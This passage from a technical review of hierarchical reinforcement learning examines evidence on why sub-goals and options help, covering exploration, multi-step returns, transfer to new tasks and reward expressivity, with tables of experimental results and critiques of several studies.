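| **High-level decisions last many steps** | H1: an episode contains fewer decisions, so rewards reach the early ones sooner | H2: the agent holds a course and gets further from its starting point |
| **High-level decisions are meaningful** | H3: the value of "go two metres north" is easier to learn than the value of a set of joint torques | H4: trying random destinations is more useful than trying random torques |

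Simple arithmetic shows why H2 is plausible. A robot that steps left or right at random 100 times typically ends up about 10 steps from where it began. If it keeps each randomly chosen direction for 10 steps, it typically ends up about 32 steps away after the same 100 steps.

In HIRO, the interval of 10 steps sets both how long the agent pursues each sub-goal while it collects experience and the length of the transitions from which the high level learns. Nachum and colleagues varied these separately. For learning, any interval above one step was enough, and longer ones brought no consistent benefit. Using several steps instead of one was crucial in the corridor and in the task with the obstructing block. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help on three tasks and made no difference in the corridor. Even an agent that chose a new sub-goal at every step often made some progress,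 unlike the flat agents, so the length of the decisions explained only part of the gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

Nachum and colleagues next tested whether an agent without a hierarchy could learn as well as HIRO when given some of HIRO's experience. Alongside HIRO, they trained a flat "shadow" agent that chose joint torques directly. It took 70% of its training data from its own attempts and 30% from HIRO's. Under H3, meaningful high-level decisions make learning easier in themselves, so the shadow agent should have done worse than HIRO. With a suitable multi-step return, it roughly matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse in the corridor.

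A multi-step return changes what a learner compares its estimates with. An ordinary value learner updates its estimate for a state from the next reward and its own estimate for the next state. With an $n$-step return, it uses the next $n$ rewards and its estimate for the state $n$ steps later:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n\,\hat V(s_{t+n}).$$

With multi-step returns, a reward at the goal changes estimates up to $n$ steps back in one update, instead of one. Three steps worked best for the shadow agent. A flat agent that used multi-step returns but collected all its own experience still made almost no progress, so these returns were not enough on their own.

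That left exploration as a possible explanation, so Nachum and colleagues built two flat methods, with no learned high level, to imitate how a hierarchy explores. Explore & Exploit trains one policy on the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen positions. At regular intervals it picks one of the two at random, with an 80% chance of picking the task policy, and lets it act until the next interval. Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward and gives control to a random one at each interval.

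Explore & Exploit performed about as well as the hierarchical agents on every task except pushing a block through the maze. Switching Ensemble did so on every task except the one with the obstructing block. Letting each policy act for several steps was almost always better than switching at every step. Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit of hierarchy on these tasks came from exploration, and that the training benefit they found came from multi-step returns. They found no support for H3.

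Switching Ensemble succeeded on three tasks without any sub-goal reward, which counts against crediting that reward for the success of hierarchical agents on those tasks. It explored well enough by giving several policies with different habits control for a while each. Only the task with the obstructing block suggests that practice at reaching places mattered in itself, and this is weak evidence because it comes from a single task.

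When Nachum and colleagues merged the separate networks for the different policies into one network with several outputs, performance fell consistently, most of all for HIRO and Explore & Exploit. So the successful "flat" methods still had some useful structure, since they kept several policies separate and switched between them at random.

Nachum and colleagues acknowledge that other designs and tasks could give different results. Their high levels made decisions at fixed intervals, they studied only two kinds of hierarchy on a small set of tasks, and they did not test transfer. They cite a precedent for their conclusion in 2008 work by Jong, Hester and Stone, who identified exploration as a key benefit of options in small grid worlds. Jong and colleagues attributed most of the other benefits to experience replay, the reuse of stored experience, which a flat agent can do just as well.

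### The number and source of sub-goals

If sub-goals help mainly by making an agent explore, their number and placement should matter because they change what the agent experiences. Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, varied both for a simulated wheeled robot in mazes. They used option-critic, which learns from the task reward alone, so a "sub-goal" in their experiments is only the place where an option ends, and the agent gets no reward for reaching it.

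They first compared option-critic with PPO, a widely used flat algorithm, over five runs per maze. In a room with small obstacles, both stopped improving after about the same number of steps (44,886 for option-critic and 49,191 for PPO). In a maze of four rooms, option-critic took 175,056 steps and PPO took 459,397. PPO's final routes were slightly shorter. This is limited evidence that hierarchy speeds up learning, because their option-critic agent stored and reused old experience, whereas PPO learns from fresh experience. Jong and colleagues had traced many earlier gains to this same difference.

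To vary the number of sub-goals, Johnson and Weitzenfeld changed a penalty that discourages the agent from ending an option. A higher penalty means longer options and fewer sub-goals. They stopped training at about 500,000 steps. Five of their eleven settings show the pattern:

| Penalty | Average option length | Steps until learning stopped | Length of the shortest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
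| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.07 | 24.6 | 419,348 | 42.6 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | 500,579 | 50.4 |

Johnson and Weitzenfeld read this as evidence that sub-goals matter, because agents with fewer did worse. But the fastest agent ended its options after about one step, which makes an option hardly different from a single action. When Johnson and Weitzenfeld forced the agent to choose again at every step in another experiment, it took 172,864 steps, compared with 118,490 for the normal version. The normal version's average ranged from 112,610 to 175,056 across their four experiments in this maze, so a difference of that size is hard to interpret.

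Johnson and Weitzenfeld also replaced the learned end points with hand-picked ones at the doorways and the goal. This more than doubled the training time, from 163,815 steps to 350,398, and lengthened the route from 32.4 steps to 43.4. They attribute the difference to exploration, because an agent that can end an option anywhere tries different options in the same place, while one that must first reach a doorway does not. But they did not measure exploration, and hand-picked doorways also make options longer. Two doorways split a good route of about 30 steps into options of about 10 steps each, and an agent that has not yet found the doorway takes far longer. The worse results may therefore come from the length of the options rather than from hand-picking the end points.

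Other agents do best with an intermediate interval. In *S3*, Srivastava and Jerath (2026) trained a two-level agent on the ant corridor with a new sub-goal every 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 steps. The agent reached the goal fastest with an interval of 10 and about as fast with 20, but training became unstable at 50 and 100. This design rewards the low level for approaching each sub-goal, so a sub-goal that is too close leaves it little to do, and one that is too far away lets its errors build up.

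In their main experiment, Srivastava and Jerath added a reward for the high level to an existing algorithm, HRAC. A second network predicts where the ant robot will end up after each sub-goal, and the high level gets a larger reward for choosing sub-goals with predictable outcomes. They compared HRAC with and without this reward over five runs of 5 million steps. In a task where the ant must push a block into a gap and cross it, the reward raised the success rate from 0% to 37%, while HIRO reached 6%. The reward made no clear difference in the corridor or in the task with the obstructing block.

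The exploration explanation doesn't easily account for this result, because the added reward steers the high level away from uncertain outcomes, whereas an exploration bonus normally steers it toward them. The reward may still improve the experience the agent learns from, since a block that falls into the wrong place ruins the rest of the episode. Srivastava and Jerath describe the reward as potential-based, but its potential depends on the chosen sub-goal, and their published algorithm has no step that adds the potential back when the high level chooses. The guarantee that potential-based rewards leave the best policy unchanged therefore doesn't clearly apply, and the agent may have a lasting preference for predictable sub-goals.

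With language models, researchers can change the sub-goals without changing the policy's structure. *Milestones over Outcome* (2026) trained models on geometry problems whose sub-goals were intermediate results that a program could check, and hid a random share of them from the reward. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 37.01% when every sub-goal was rewarded to 33.49% when only the final answer was. On a general reasoning benchmark, however, the model trained with 30% of the sub-goals hidden did best. Because the experiment compares accuracy after training, it does not show whether the sub-goals changed what the models tried or only gave more precise credit for what they would have tried anyway.

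The source of the sub-goals seems to matter less than whether they fit the task. In *SCOPE* (2025), a language model wrote sub-goals once for an agent that collected items in text-based environments. This agent performed about 2% worse than one with hand-made sub-goals, which were more precise. *SCOPE* also swapped item names in up to 100% of the sub-goals so they no longer matched the environment. Vague sub-goals still helped if they matched the environment, but mismatched ones did not.

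### Gains without better exploration

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset does no exploring, so any benefit it gets from a hierarchy must have a cause other than better exploration. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way on four very long simulated robot tasks, including one with eight cubes and one in a giant maze. The datasets held up to a billion steps and covered the behaviour the tasks required. Four standard methods still levelled off well below full success, and all four failed completely on the cube task. Networks of up to 591 million parameters did not solve the problem.

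Park and colleagues attribute worse performance on longer tasks to the number of steps over which errors accumulate. A one-step learner bases its value estimate for each state on its estimate for the next state, which also contains an error. They isolated this effect with a simulated combination lock, in which the agent must choose the right one of two actions in every state and goes back to the start after a mistake. With 4,096 states, a one-step learner depends on a chain of 4,096 estimates, while a learner with 64-step returns depends on a chain of 64. The one-step learner's performance fell faster as the lock got longer.

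Multi-step returns substantially improved the results on the robot tasks, which agrees with Nachum and colleagues. But SHARSA, which generally did best, also split the policy into levels, so that neither level had to map a state directly to the right action for a very distant goal. SHARSA learns its behaviour by imitating the dataset, and the task reward stays sparse. The gain therefore comes from shorter chains of estimates and simpler policies, without a sub-goal reward or better exploration. H1 and perhaps H3 may matter more on long enough tasks than they did for the ant.

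A reward can also speed up learning by being easier to predict. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) splits the task reward into parts that add up to the whole, learns a separate value function for each part, and chooses actions by the sum:

$$R = \sum_k R_k, \qquad Q_{\text{sum}}(s,a) = \sum_k Q_k(s,a).$$

In the first test, an agent collected five pieces of fruit from ten possible locations. An ordinary value function has to cover 638 combinations of remaining fruit for every position of the agent, whereas a value function for one location depends only on the agent's position and whether that location still has its fruit. With an identical network, an agent with ten separate value functions, one per location, learned clearly better than an agent with a single one. All training data came from a policy that moved at random, so exploration could not explain the difference.

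However, the summed values may not lead to the best policy, because each part ignores the others. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the method scored 25,304 points, against 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier learning algorithm. This comparison is harder to interpret because the agent used about 1,800 value functions, extra knowledge about the game's objects and its own exploration bonuses, and it did very poorly without any exploration. Unlike a sub-goal's pseudo-reward, which is no longer needed once its option is trained, these values help choose every action for as long as the agent runs.

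### Separating the reward from the policy

The most direct test trains all four combinations of flat and hierarchical rewards and policies. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) did this with an algorithm fast enough to train a hierarchical agent for billions of steps. Their full agent, SOL, had several options, each with its own reward, and a controller that learned from the task reward which option to run and for how long. A second hierarchical agent and a flat agent used only the task reward. Another flat agent used a weighted sum of the task and option rewards, with weights chosen by a systematic search.

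One task was a G-shaped maze in which the agent starts close to the goal but behind a wall. It earns reward for getting closer, so it has to give up reward at first in order to go round. SOL had one option for each of the four directions of movement and one for the task reward. The success rates were:

| | Flat policy | Hierarchical policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Task reward only** | 0% | 0% |
| **Task and option rewards** | 0% | about 70% |

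Neither ingredient helped without the other. Henaff and colleagues found the same pattern in a game where the agent has 40 steps to collect gold pieces worth 1 point each and leave by a staircase worth 20. The best plan is to collect gold for 16 steps, which yields 8 pieces, and then walk 24 steps to the stairs, for a total of 28 points. SOL scored close to 28, while the other agents scored between 20 and 23. After 30 billion steps on NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, SOL scored higher than the three other agents, whose scores were similar.

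In NetHack, the option rewards may have done so little for a flat agent because one of them rewarded gains in health and penalized losses. A flat agent with this bonus learns to avoid the fights it must win to score. SOL can run its health option when it is wounded and its score option at other times. Similarly, a collision penalty may help the courier in a crowded corridor but hinder it in an empty one, and a fixed weight has to compromise between the two.

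Henaff and colleagues designed the G-shaped maze after flat agents had largely solved the standard ones, so the results show how hierarchy performs on tasks chosen to need it. However, the option rewards did not have to be very good. Duplicate options made little difference on the two smaller games, and useless ones slowed SOL down without lowering its final performance. SOL also reached similar final scores when all but one of the option rewards came from an algorithm that rewards options for visiting different states from one another. That fits the exploration explanation, because such rewards contain no information about the task but still make the agent try different things.

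Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) extended SOL in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* by letting the controller mix rewards. The controller sets a weight for each reward function instead of choosing one option, and the low-level policy acts to maximise the weighted sum for up to 128 steps. They trained it on NetHack for 40 billion steps and compared it with PPO, PPO with added bonuses, and SOL, using five runs per method. The task reward was for revealing new parts of the map. The four other rewards were for returning to an earlier level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience.

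The new agent learned more slowly than the others at first, but overtook them after about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest score. It also found Sokoban, a side branch the player reaches by going back up a staircase, about twice as often as the next best agent. Hierarchy here slowed early learning but improved the final result, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

To test whether the controller helped by planning far ahead, Matthews and colleagues varied its discount factor in runs of 8 billion steps. PPO improved as its discount factor rose to 0.9995 and collapsed beyond that, so distant rewards matter in NetHack. The hierarchical agent's performance hardly changed. Even with a controller discount factor close to 0.99, at which a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, the agent beat PPO at PPO's best setting. Increasing the number of reward functions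 from two to five generally raised the hierarchical agent's score and lowered SOL's. Matthews and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from exploration rather than long-term reasoning.

Their evidence supports that conclusion but does not prove it. The low level kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout, so part of the agent still took distant rewards into account. Since the task itself was to reveal the map, a high score could mean either that the agent explored well during training or that it had simply learned the task. The flat baseline may also have had poor weights, because the experimenters tried the bonuses one at a time and all together but could not run all 81 combinations.

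The gain in these experiments cannot be divided into fixed shares for the reward and the policy. In the fruit task, the gain came from the reward, since the network and the experience were the same. With fixed datasets, it came from multi-step returns and the split policy. On the hard exploration tasks, the reward and the policy work together, because separate rewards give the agent distinct behaviours and the policy structure lets it stick with one and then switch. For the ant, random switching was a good enough substitute for a learned high level. It is unknown whether that is also true of NetHack, because neither Henaff and colleagues nor Matthews and colleagues trained a flat shadow agent on their hierarchical agent's experience. If such an agent did equally well, designers could use the hierarchy for training and then discard it.

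## Transfer tests on new tasks

Transfer occurs when training on one task, the source, changes how an agent learns or performs another, the target. Suppose the courier robot can deliver to one desk, and its owner moves the desk to another room. Researchers measure transfer by comparing the trained robot with one that starts from scratch. Jumpstart is the difference in their performance before any training on the target. Time to threshold is the experience a robot needs to reach a set level, such as delivering in 80% of episodes. Asymptotic performance is the level at which the robot stops improving.

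These measures can conflict. Suppose the untrained robot starts at 0%, needs 10,000 episodes to reach 80% and ends at 95%. The trained one starts at 30%, needs 2,000 episodes and ends at 85%, because it never fully unlearns an old habit. It does better on the first two measures and worse on the third. If its original training took 9,000 episodes, it has used more experience in total, so transfer saves experience overall only if the desk moves again. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, do not count the source training against transfer, since each reuse spreads it over more tasks.

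### Skills and reward structures

The robot can reuse a skill, such as its policy for fetching the key. It can also reuse the reward structure, meaning the stages and the reward for each, and learn new skills to fit it. If its owner replaces its wheels with legs, the stages still apply, though the old motor commands no longer work. The robot can reuse its key-fetching skill if the same key now opens a cupboard, but the old stages no longer apply.

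Dividing a task should help because, as in Dietterich's taxi task, a subtask can ignore details that matter only to the whole task. In a building with 100 positions and 10 possible desks, a flat policy for the whole task must handle up to 1,000 combinations of position and desk while the robot is fetching the key. The key-fetching skill must handle only 100 positions, since the way to the key doesn't depend on where the parcel goes. An eleventh desk adds 100 unfamiliar combinations for the flat policy and none for the skill. This assumes that there is only one key. With two, the better key may depend on the desk, as the better door did in the room with two doors.

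### Skills that depend only on nearby outcomes

Vereecken and colleagues, whose paper describes work they did up to June 2021, wanted a way to recognise when states in different tasks call for the same behaviour. They start from outcomes, which are events that can matter to the reward. Related tasks share a list of outcomes but may value them differently:

$$r(s,a,s') = \sigma(s,a,s')^{\top} w.$$

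Here $\sigma$ indicates which outcomes a step produces, and $w$ contains the task's reward for each outcome. In one example, stepping on a green tile gives a reward of 10 in both tasks, while stepping on a red tile gives −10 in the first task and −1 in the second.

Two states are outcome equivalent if every sequence of actions has the same expected sequence of outcomes from both. An agent can treat such states as one, even if they belong to different tasks. Vereecken and colleagues generated 660 small grid tasks with 2,544 states in total, and found that only 370 of the states were distinct under this definition.

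Two terms describe how far a policy transfers. Transfer cover is the set of target states that match a state in the source, so it indicates how often the old policy applies. Transfer value is how well the transferred policy can perform, judged by the best policy that remains possible once the agent treats matching states alike. Increasing one tends to reduce the other. For example, looking only three actions ahead reduces the 370 distinct states to 217, which creates more matches but may merge states that need different actions.

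Whole tasks seldom have equivalent states, because a wall anywhere in a maze changes the outcome of some sequence of actions. Vereecken and colleagues illustrate this with three mazes that have no equivalent states. However, the first and third mazes both include a walk up the same kind of corridor, and when that subtask is considered on its own, every state has an equivalent. Together, the first two mazes contain every subtask of the third, so an agent with skills from both would only have to learn when to use each skill.

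Vereecken and colleagues tested transfer with options that receive only the outcomes of the next few actions as input. A high-level policy receives the full state and is trained from scratch on each new task. In the first test, an agent on a 4-by-4 grid collects wood and stone, makes a handle and a head, and combines them into a hammer. The researchers generated 100 such tasks, extracted options from one solved run of each of 99, and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for every task. Agents with options learned faster than agents without them at every lookahead from one to four actions. A lookahead of three worked best, and four did worse, probably because the options then distinguished more states and needed more examples.

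The second test varied the task's length by having an agent pass through two to five rooms, some with locked doors and keys. Options didn't help with two rooms and helped most with five, where only the agents with outcome-based options earned a positive return on average. Options learned only from two-room tasks did almost as well on longer tasks as options learned from tasks of the same length. This is good evidence that skills carry over to longer tasks made of familiar parts.

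The experiments are weaker evidence about sub-goal rewards because the options were trained to imitate solved runs, with no reward for reaching a sub-goal. The options also had perfect predictions of future outcomes. A real agent would have to learn to make these predictions, and the experiments don't account for the training needed.

### When only the goal moves

If the building stays the same and only the desk moves, the agent can reuse what it knows about getting around. The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, separates where an agent goes from what it earns there:

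$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

The table $M$ gives the discounted number of future visits to each state $s'$ from each state $s$, and $R$ gives the reward in each state. When the rewards change, the agent keeps $M$ and only has to multiply it by the new $R$ to get the new value of its current policy.

The weakness is that $M$ depends on the policy. Suppose the courier robot always walks from a doorway to desk A in 10 steps, where the episode ends, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The doorway's entry for desk A is then $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, and its entry for desk B is zero. If the parcel now has to go to desk B, the formula gives the doorway a value of zero. That is correct for a robot that still walks to desk A, but it doesn't help the robot find desk B. As the robot learns the new route, $M$ has to change too.

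Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, build a table of visit counts under a policy that can choose options as well as single actions. An agent may need the same option to reach the next room for many different goals, so the table should change less when the goal moves. They derive the options without a task, from the visit table of an agent that wanders at random. They extract that table's main patterns and use each one to score every state. An option's pseudo-reward is the increase in its score from one step to the next.

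The agent learns eight such options only once. When the goal moves, it relearns its action values, and in the main experiment it also keeps updating the visit table. In other experiments, Yu and Lengyel averaged the tables from several practice goals beforehand and kept the average fixed.

The main test used four rooms, with a first goal 10 steps from the start and a second goal 18 steps away. No option ended at either goal. The flat and hierarchical agents had the same actions and eight options, and differed only in the table that described each state. Transfer was measured by the number of episodes needed for the second goal relative to the first. Over 20 runs, the hierarchical table gave significantly better transfer (p = 0.008) and also changed less than the flat one. An agent with a flat table based on random wandering did markedly worse after the goal moved.

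Because the options were the same, this comparison isolates the value of the hierarchical description. But the grids were small enough to list every state, and their layout never changed between goals. An agent without the hierarchical table, which stored old policies and chose among them using the new rewards, did about as well, and combining the two methods did better still.

### Reusing reward machines

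Reward machines, which track the stages of a task, let an agent transfer the reward structure itself to new tasks. *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) allows one machine to call another. For example, the machine for making a book calls the machines for making paper and leather. The agent first learns machines and policies for simple tasks, then builds on them in harder tasks.

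For a task of filling a bucket with milk, the program found the machine in 1.5 seconds when it could call the existing machine for making a bucket. Without that machine, the same program took 3.2 seconds, and three other methods took between 17 and 348 seconds. These times cover only the search, not the training of policies. Old skills also helped the agent collect the successful episodes that the search requires. In a grid of four rooms with lava, an agent restricted to single actions needed 128 times as many episodes to collect the successful ones. The old skills helped less in an open grid without lava, where success by chance is easier.

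An ordinary reward machine is defined in terms of particular objects, which limits where it can be reused. To track visits to all the yellow checkpoints in any order, it needs a stage for every possible set of checkpoints visited so far, so two checkpoints require 4 stages and six require 64. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) lets a transition depend on a general statement, such as "the agent has visited all yellow checkpoints". The machine then needs only two stages for any number of checkpoints, one for visiting them and one for walking to the goal.

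Ardon and colleagues had an agent learn a reward machine on a task with two yellow checkpoints, then reused the machine unchanged on tasks with four and six. The agent kept its policy for walking to the goal and retrained its policy for visiting checkpoints, starting from the old version. In both cases it learned the best policy much sooner than an agent that started from scratch. The checkpoint policy still has to take account of which checkpoints the agent has visited, so with six checkpoints the policy's input, rather than the machine, has to distinguish the 64 possible combinations. The agent that started from scratch also had to discover the machine, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of reusing the machine from that of reusing the policies.

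### Stage rewards from robot demonstrations

A designer can also let a program find the stages in recordings of people doing the task. In *GORDON* (2026), Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues used 25 videos of an operator controlling a simulated robot arm for each task. Their method describes each frame by its objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot. The reward rises as the objects approach their arrangement at the end of the videos. Because it tends to rise in steps, the method can cut the videos at those steps and train a separate reward and policy for each stage.

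Protopapa and colleagues compared this with a single hand-made reward for the whole task, with hand-made rewards for each stage, and with RoboHorizon, an earlier system in which a language model divides the task and writes the rewards. The success rates on four long tasks were:

| Task | One hand-made reward | Hand-made stage rewards | RoboHorizon | GORDON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 0% | 62.5% | 48.2% | 95.0% |
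| Put shoes in a box | 0% | 68.7% | 31.2% | 81.5% |
| Take shoes out of a box | 0% | 41.2% | 36.5% | 56.2% |
| Empty a container | 0% | 23.8% | 40.5% | 64.8% |
| Average | 0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 74.4% |

With one reward for the whole task, the robot opened the drawer every time but never put the item inside. GORDON and the hand-made stage rewards both used separate policies and the same procedure for switching between them, so reward quality probably explains much of the gap between their results. However, the results varied widely across the five runs. The comparison with RoboHorizon is looser because its figures come from its own publication and a different simulator.

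In the shoe task, a robot trained with the distance-based reward alone learned to open the box but placed the first shoe in only 2.5% of attempts. Adding a learned bonus for completing the stage raised this rate to 98.8%.

These experiments used information from videos to train the robot on the tasks shown in those videos, and didn't test new tasks. The closest they came to changing the conditions was recolouring the scene. With the new colours, a competing reward based on raw pixels gave successful attempts a lower total than failed ones, on average. GORDON's reward didn't change, as one would expect, because it is based on a description that contains no colours.

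### When transfer makes things worse

Transfer is negative when an agent does worse on the target task than it would have done without training on the source task. The room with two doors shows how a good sub-goal reward can cause this. Pseudo-rewards taught the agent to leave by the far door, 5 steps away instead of 3, because the goal was close behind it. If the goal moves to a place 4 steps from the near door and 12 from the far one, the old skill still takes the agent through the far door, and it needs 17 steps instead of 7. An agent trained without pseudo-rewards, which did worse on the source task, would use the near door. If the agent had a separate skill for each door, the high level could switch to the skill for the near door.

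Even a strict test for matching states can accept a misleading policy. In a counterexample by Vereecken and colleagues, the agent can earn 1 immediately or move on. In the source task, moving on also earns 1, so both choices are optimal. In the target task, moving on leads at random to one of two states, and an agent that observes which one it reached can always earn 2. Any sequence of actions fixed in advance still averages 1, so the test treats the two starting states as equivalent. A policy that learned to take the immediate 1 in the source task therefore earns half the possible reward in the target. Vereecken and colleagues consider such cases contrived, and prove that the matching is safe if the outcomes have the same rewards in both tasks and a fixed plan does as well as choosing actions in response to the states reached, which covers every deterministic task.

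A more ordinary problem is having too many skills. Each option is one more choice for the high level to learn about, which probably explains why options didn't help in the two-room tasks. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues found a similar problem when searching for reward machines. In the setting with the book and bucket tasks, their program learned five to seven times faster when they offered it only the machines that a task needed. An agent that kept every skill it learned would eventually need a way to ignore most of them.

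Skills can also depend on the order in which the agent practised them. Protopapa and colleagues train each policy from positions close to where the previous stage leaves the objects, and a motion planner moves the arm into place between stages. In the shoe task, the three policies succeeded in 98.8%, 98.8% and 95.0% of attempts when tested separately. If their failures were independent, the full sequence would succeed about 93% of the time, but it succeeded only 81.5% of the time. This drop occurred even in the order used for training, and the experiments tested no other order. The courier's door-opening skill has the same weakness if it has only ever started from where the key hangs. In a building where a receptionist hands over the key, the sub-goal is the same but the robot starts from an unfamiliar position.

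In the hammer experiments, the set of options seemed to have a subtler effect. An agent could make the handle or the head first, and the order that most agents settled on differed from one set of options to another. Both orders were equally good in this task, so the preference did not hurt performance. In a task that allowed only one order, the wrong set of options might slow the agent down.

### New tasks made from the designer's sub-goals

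Most of these target tasks suit the sub-goals because the designers built them from the same parts. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues chose tasks that they could define in terms of one another. In the hammer experiments, the list of outcomes includes gaining a handle and gaining a head, which are the stages of the task. Ardon and colleagues' machine needs a function that reports which checkpoint the agent has reached and the checkpoint's colour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) object that someone has to supply this function for each environment, and that the tests used only small, discrete grids. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the designer would have to fix the relevant range in advance.

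Good results on such tasks show that an agent can reuse a suitable decomposition, but not how it would cope with a task that needs a different one. Suppose the courier moves to a building where the door opens with a code. Its detector has no event for learning the code, and its key-fetching skill leads it away from the keypad. Testing it in a hundred more buildings with keys and locks would never reveal this problem. This objection applies less to Yu and Lengyel's test, because the options come from the layout and the goals lie away from the places where options end. Still, every task in it consists of reaching a location. In a harder test, one group would set the sub-goals and another would choose the new tasks without seeing those sub-goals.

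## Comparisons of flat and hierarchical specifications of behaviour

Transfer tests record whether an agent completes a task, but the owner of a courier robot may also care how it does so. Suppose the robot has two parcels for each of two floors. The owner wants it to finish one floor before starting the other, and to keep away from the stairs while carrying a parcel. A robot that alternates between floors and passes close to the stairs still delivers everything, so the reward for deliveries does little to discourage this behaviour.

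Qian and colleagues write such wishes as two reward functions:

$$r_L(s,o,a) \quad\text{and}\quad r_H(o^-,s,o).$$

Here $o$ is the current option and $o^-$ is the previous one. The low-level reward $r_L$ can express the wish about the stairs, and the high-level reward $r_H$ can express the wish about the floors. Qian and colleagues add $r_L$ to the pseudo-reward for finishing the subtask and $r_H$ to the task reward that the option earns, so the agent still has a reason to finish.

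### What a flat reward can express

Qian and colleagues prove that hierarchical reward functions can express some preferences about behaviour that no flat reward $r(s,a)$ can. Suppose a courier has delivered one parcel on each of two floors, and its state records only its position and the remaining parcels. Its owner wants it to stay with the floor it served last. The state is the same whichever floor that was, so a flat reward must give the same action the same value in both cases, even though it is right in one and wrong in the other. The high-level reward can give it different values because it also depends on the previous option, $o^-$. Similarly, the low-level reward $r_L$ can express preferences that depend on the current option, which a function without that option as an input cannot.

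Both proofs are correct, but they depend on what the state leaves out. If the state also records the last floor served, a flat reward can express the same ordering. Qian and colleagues do this themselves when they treat the pair $(o^-,s)$ as the high level's state to show that standard algorithms can train it. Similarly, $r_L$ is an ordinary flat reward once the state includes the current option. The result is therefore about memory, which a reward machine can also supply by tracking the stage of the task. Qian and colleagues did not include reward machines in their experiments. Their own reward has a similar limit, since the only history it uses is the previous option. To express a preference that every third parcel go upstairs, the designer would again have to add something to the state, in this case a count.

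Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any flat reward. One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only the agent's position. Always going left and always going up are both acceptable. But if both policies are optimal, then left and up are both best choices in every cell the two policies share, so an agent that switches between them does just as well. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a flat reward can single out a set of policies as optimal exactly when one can describe the set by listing the allowed actions in each state, with every combination permitted. The reward can then be 0 for a listed action and −1 for any other.

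A flat reward can therefore specify "always go left" but not "pick any direction and stick to it". An owner who doesn't mind which direction the agent takes could specify left and be satisfied with the result. The difference between getting one acceptable behaviour and specifying all the acceptable ones matters for the experiments below.

Tasks that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks, each defined as a set of acceptable policies, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A designer would have to run it on the environment the agent will act in, because a task can have a suitable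 reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

More expressive alternatives can't express every task either. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and proved that reward machines, temporal logic formulas and three other formalisms can each express a task that the other four can't. Some formalisms can express everything these five can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can optimise them in general.

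### Rewards written by a language model

Qian and colleagues tested their formulation in three simulated environments:

| Environment | Task | Wish about order | Wish about execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver four supplies of two types | Finish one type before starting the other | Avoid danger zones while delivering |
| iTHOR, a simulated household | Move apples and eggs from a table to the sink | Alternate between apples and eggs | Keep 1.5 metres from a stool when fetching or placing an egg |
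| Kitchen, based on the video game Overcooked | Make a salad | Chop the tomato, then the onion, then the lettuce | None |

The language model GPT-4o wrote the reward functions as code from a description of the environment and the desired behaviour. It produced 24 candidates per setting, in three batches of eight. Each candidate was used to train the same kind of two-level agent, with flat rewards added at both levels, so both conditions had the same policy structure.

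Qian and colleagues discarded code that failed basic checks, and scored only agents that completed the task. They call an agent expert-level if it earns the highest possible score on their own hand-written versions of the wishes. The shares of expert-level agents were:

| | No reward for the wishes | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
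| Kitchen | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages come from few agents. In Kitchen, they correspond to 13 of 14 agents with hierarchical rewards and 1 of 10 with flat ones. In Rescue World, they fit 9 of 13 and as few as 1 of 8.

Scoring only the agents that finished makes both methods look more dependable than they are, but it doesn't create the gap between them. Flat rewards failed more often at the earlier stages, so the filter removed more of them. Of the 24 Kitchen candidates for each method, 13 hierarchical rewards (54%) and 1 flat reward (4%) led to an expert-level agent. A designer who asked GPT-4o for a single hierarchical reward would have had about an even chance of getting a good one, not a 93% chance.

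The prompts are a more serious problem in Rescue World and iTHOR. GPT-4o wrote the hierarchical rewards from separate prompts, one for the wish about order and one for the wish about execution, with a function for each. It was given both wishes together for the flat rewards and had to satisfy them in one function. This is a harder task, which may explain some of the gap. It would have been fairer to request two flat functions, one per wish, and add them.

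Qian and colleagues also wrote rewards by hand for all three environments. In Rescue World and iTHOR, all the agents with hand-written hierarchical rewards followed the ordering wish perfectly, and none of those with flat rewards did. Qian and colleagues take this to confirm that flat rewards can't capture the two wishes, but the environments don't fully support that conclusion.

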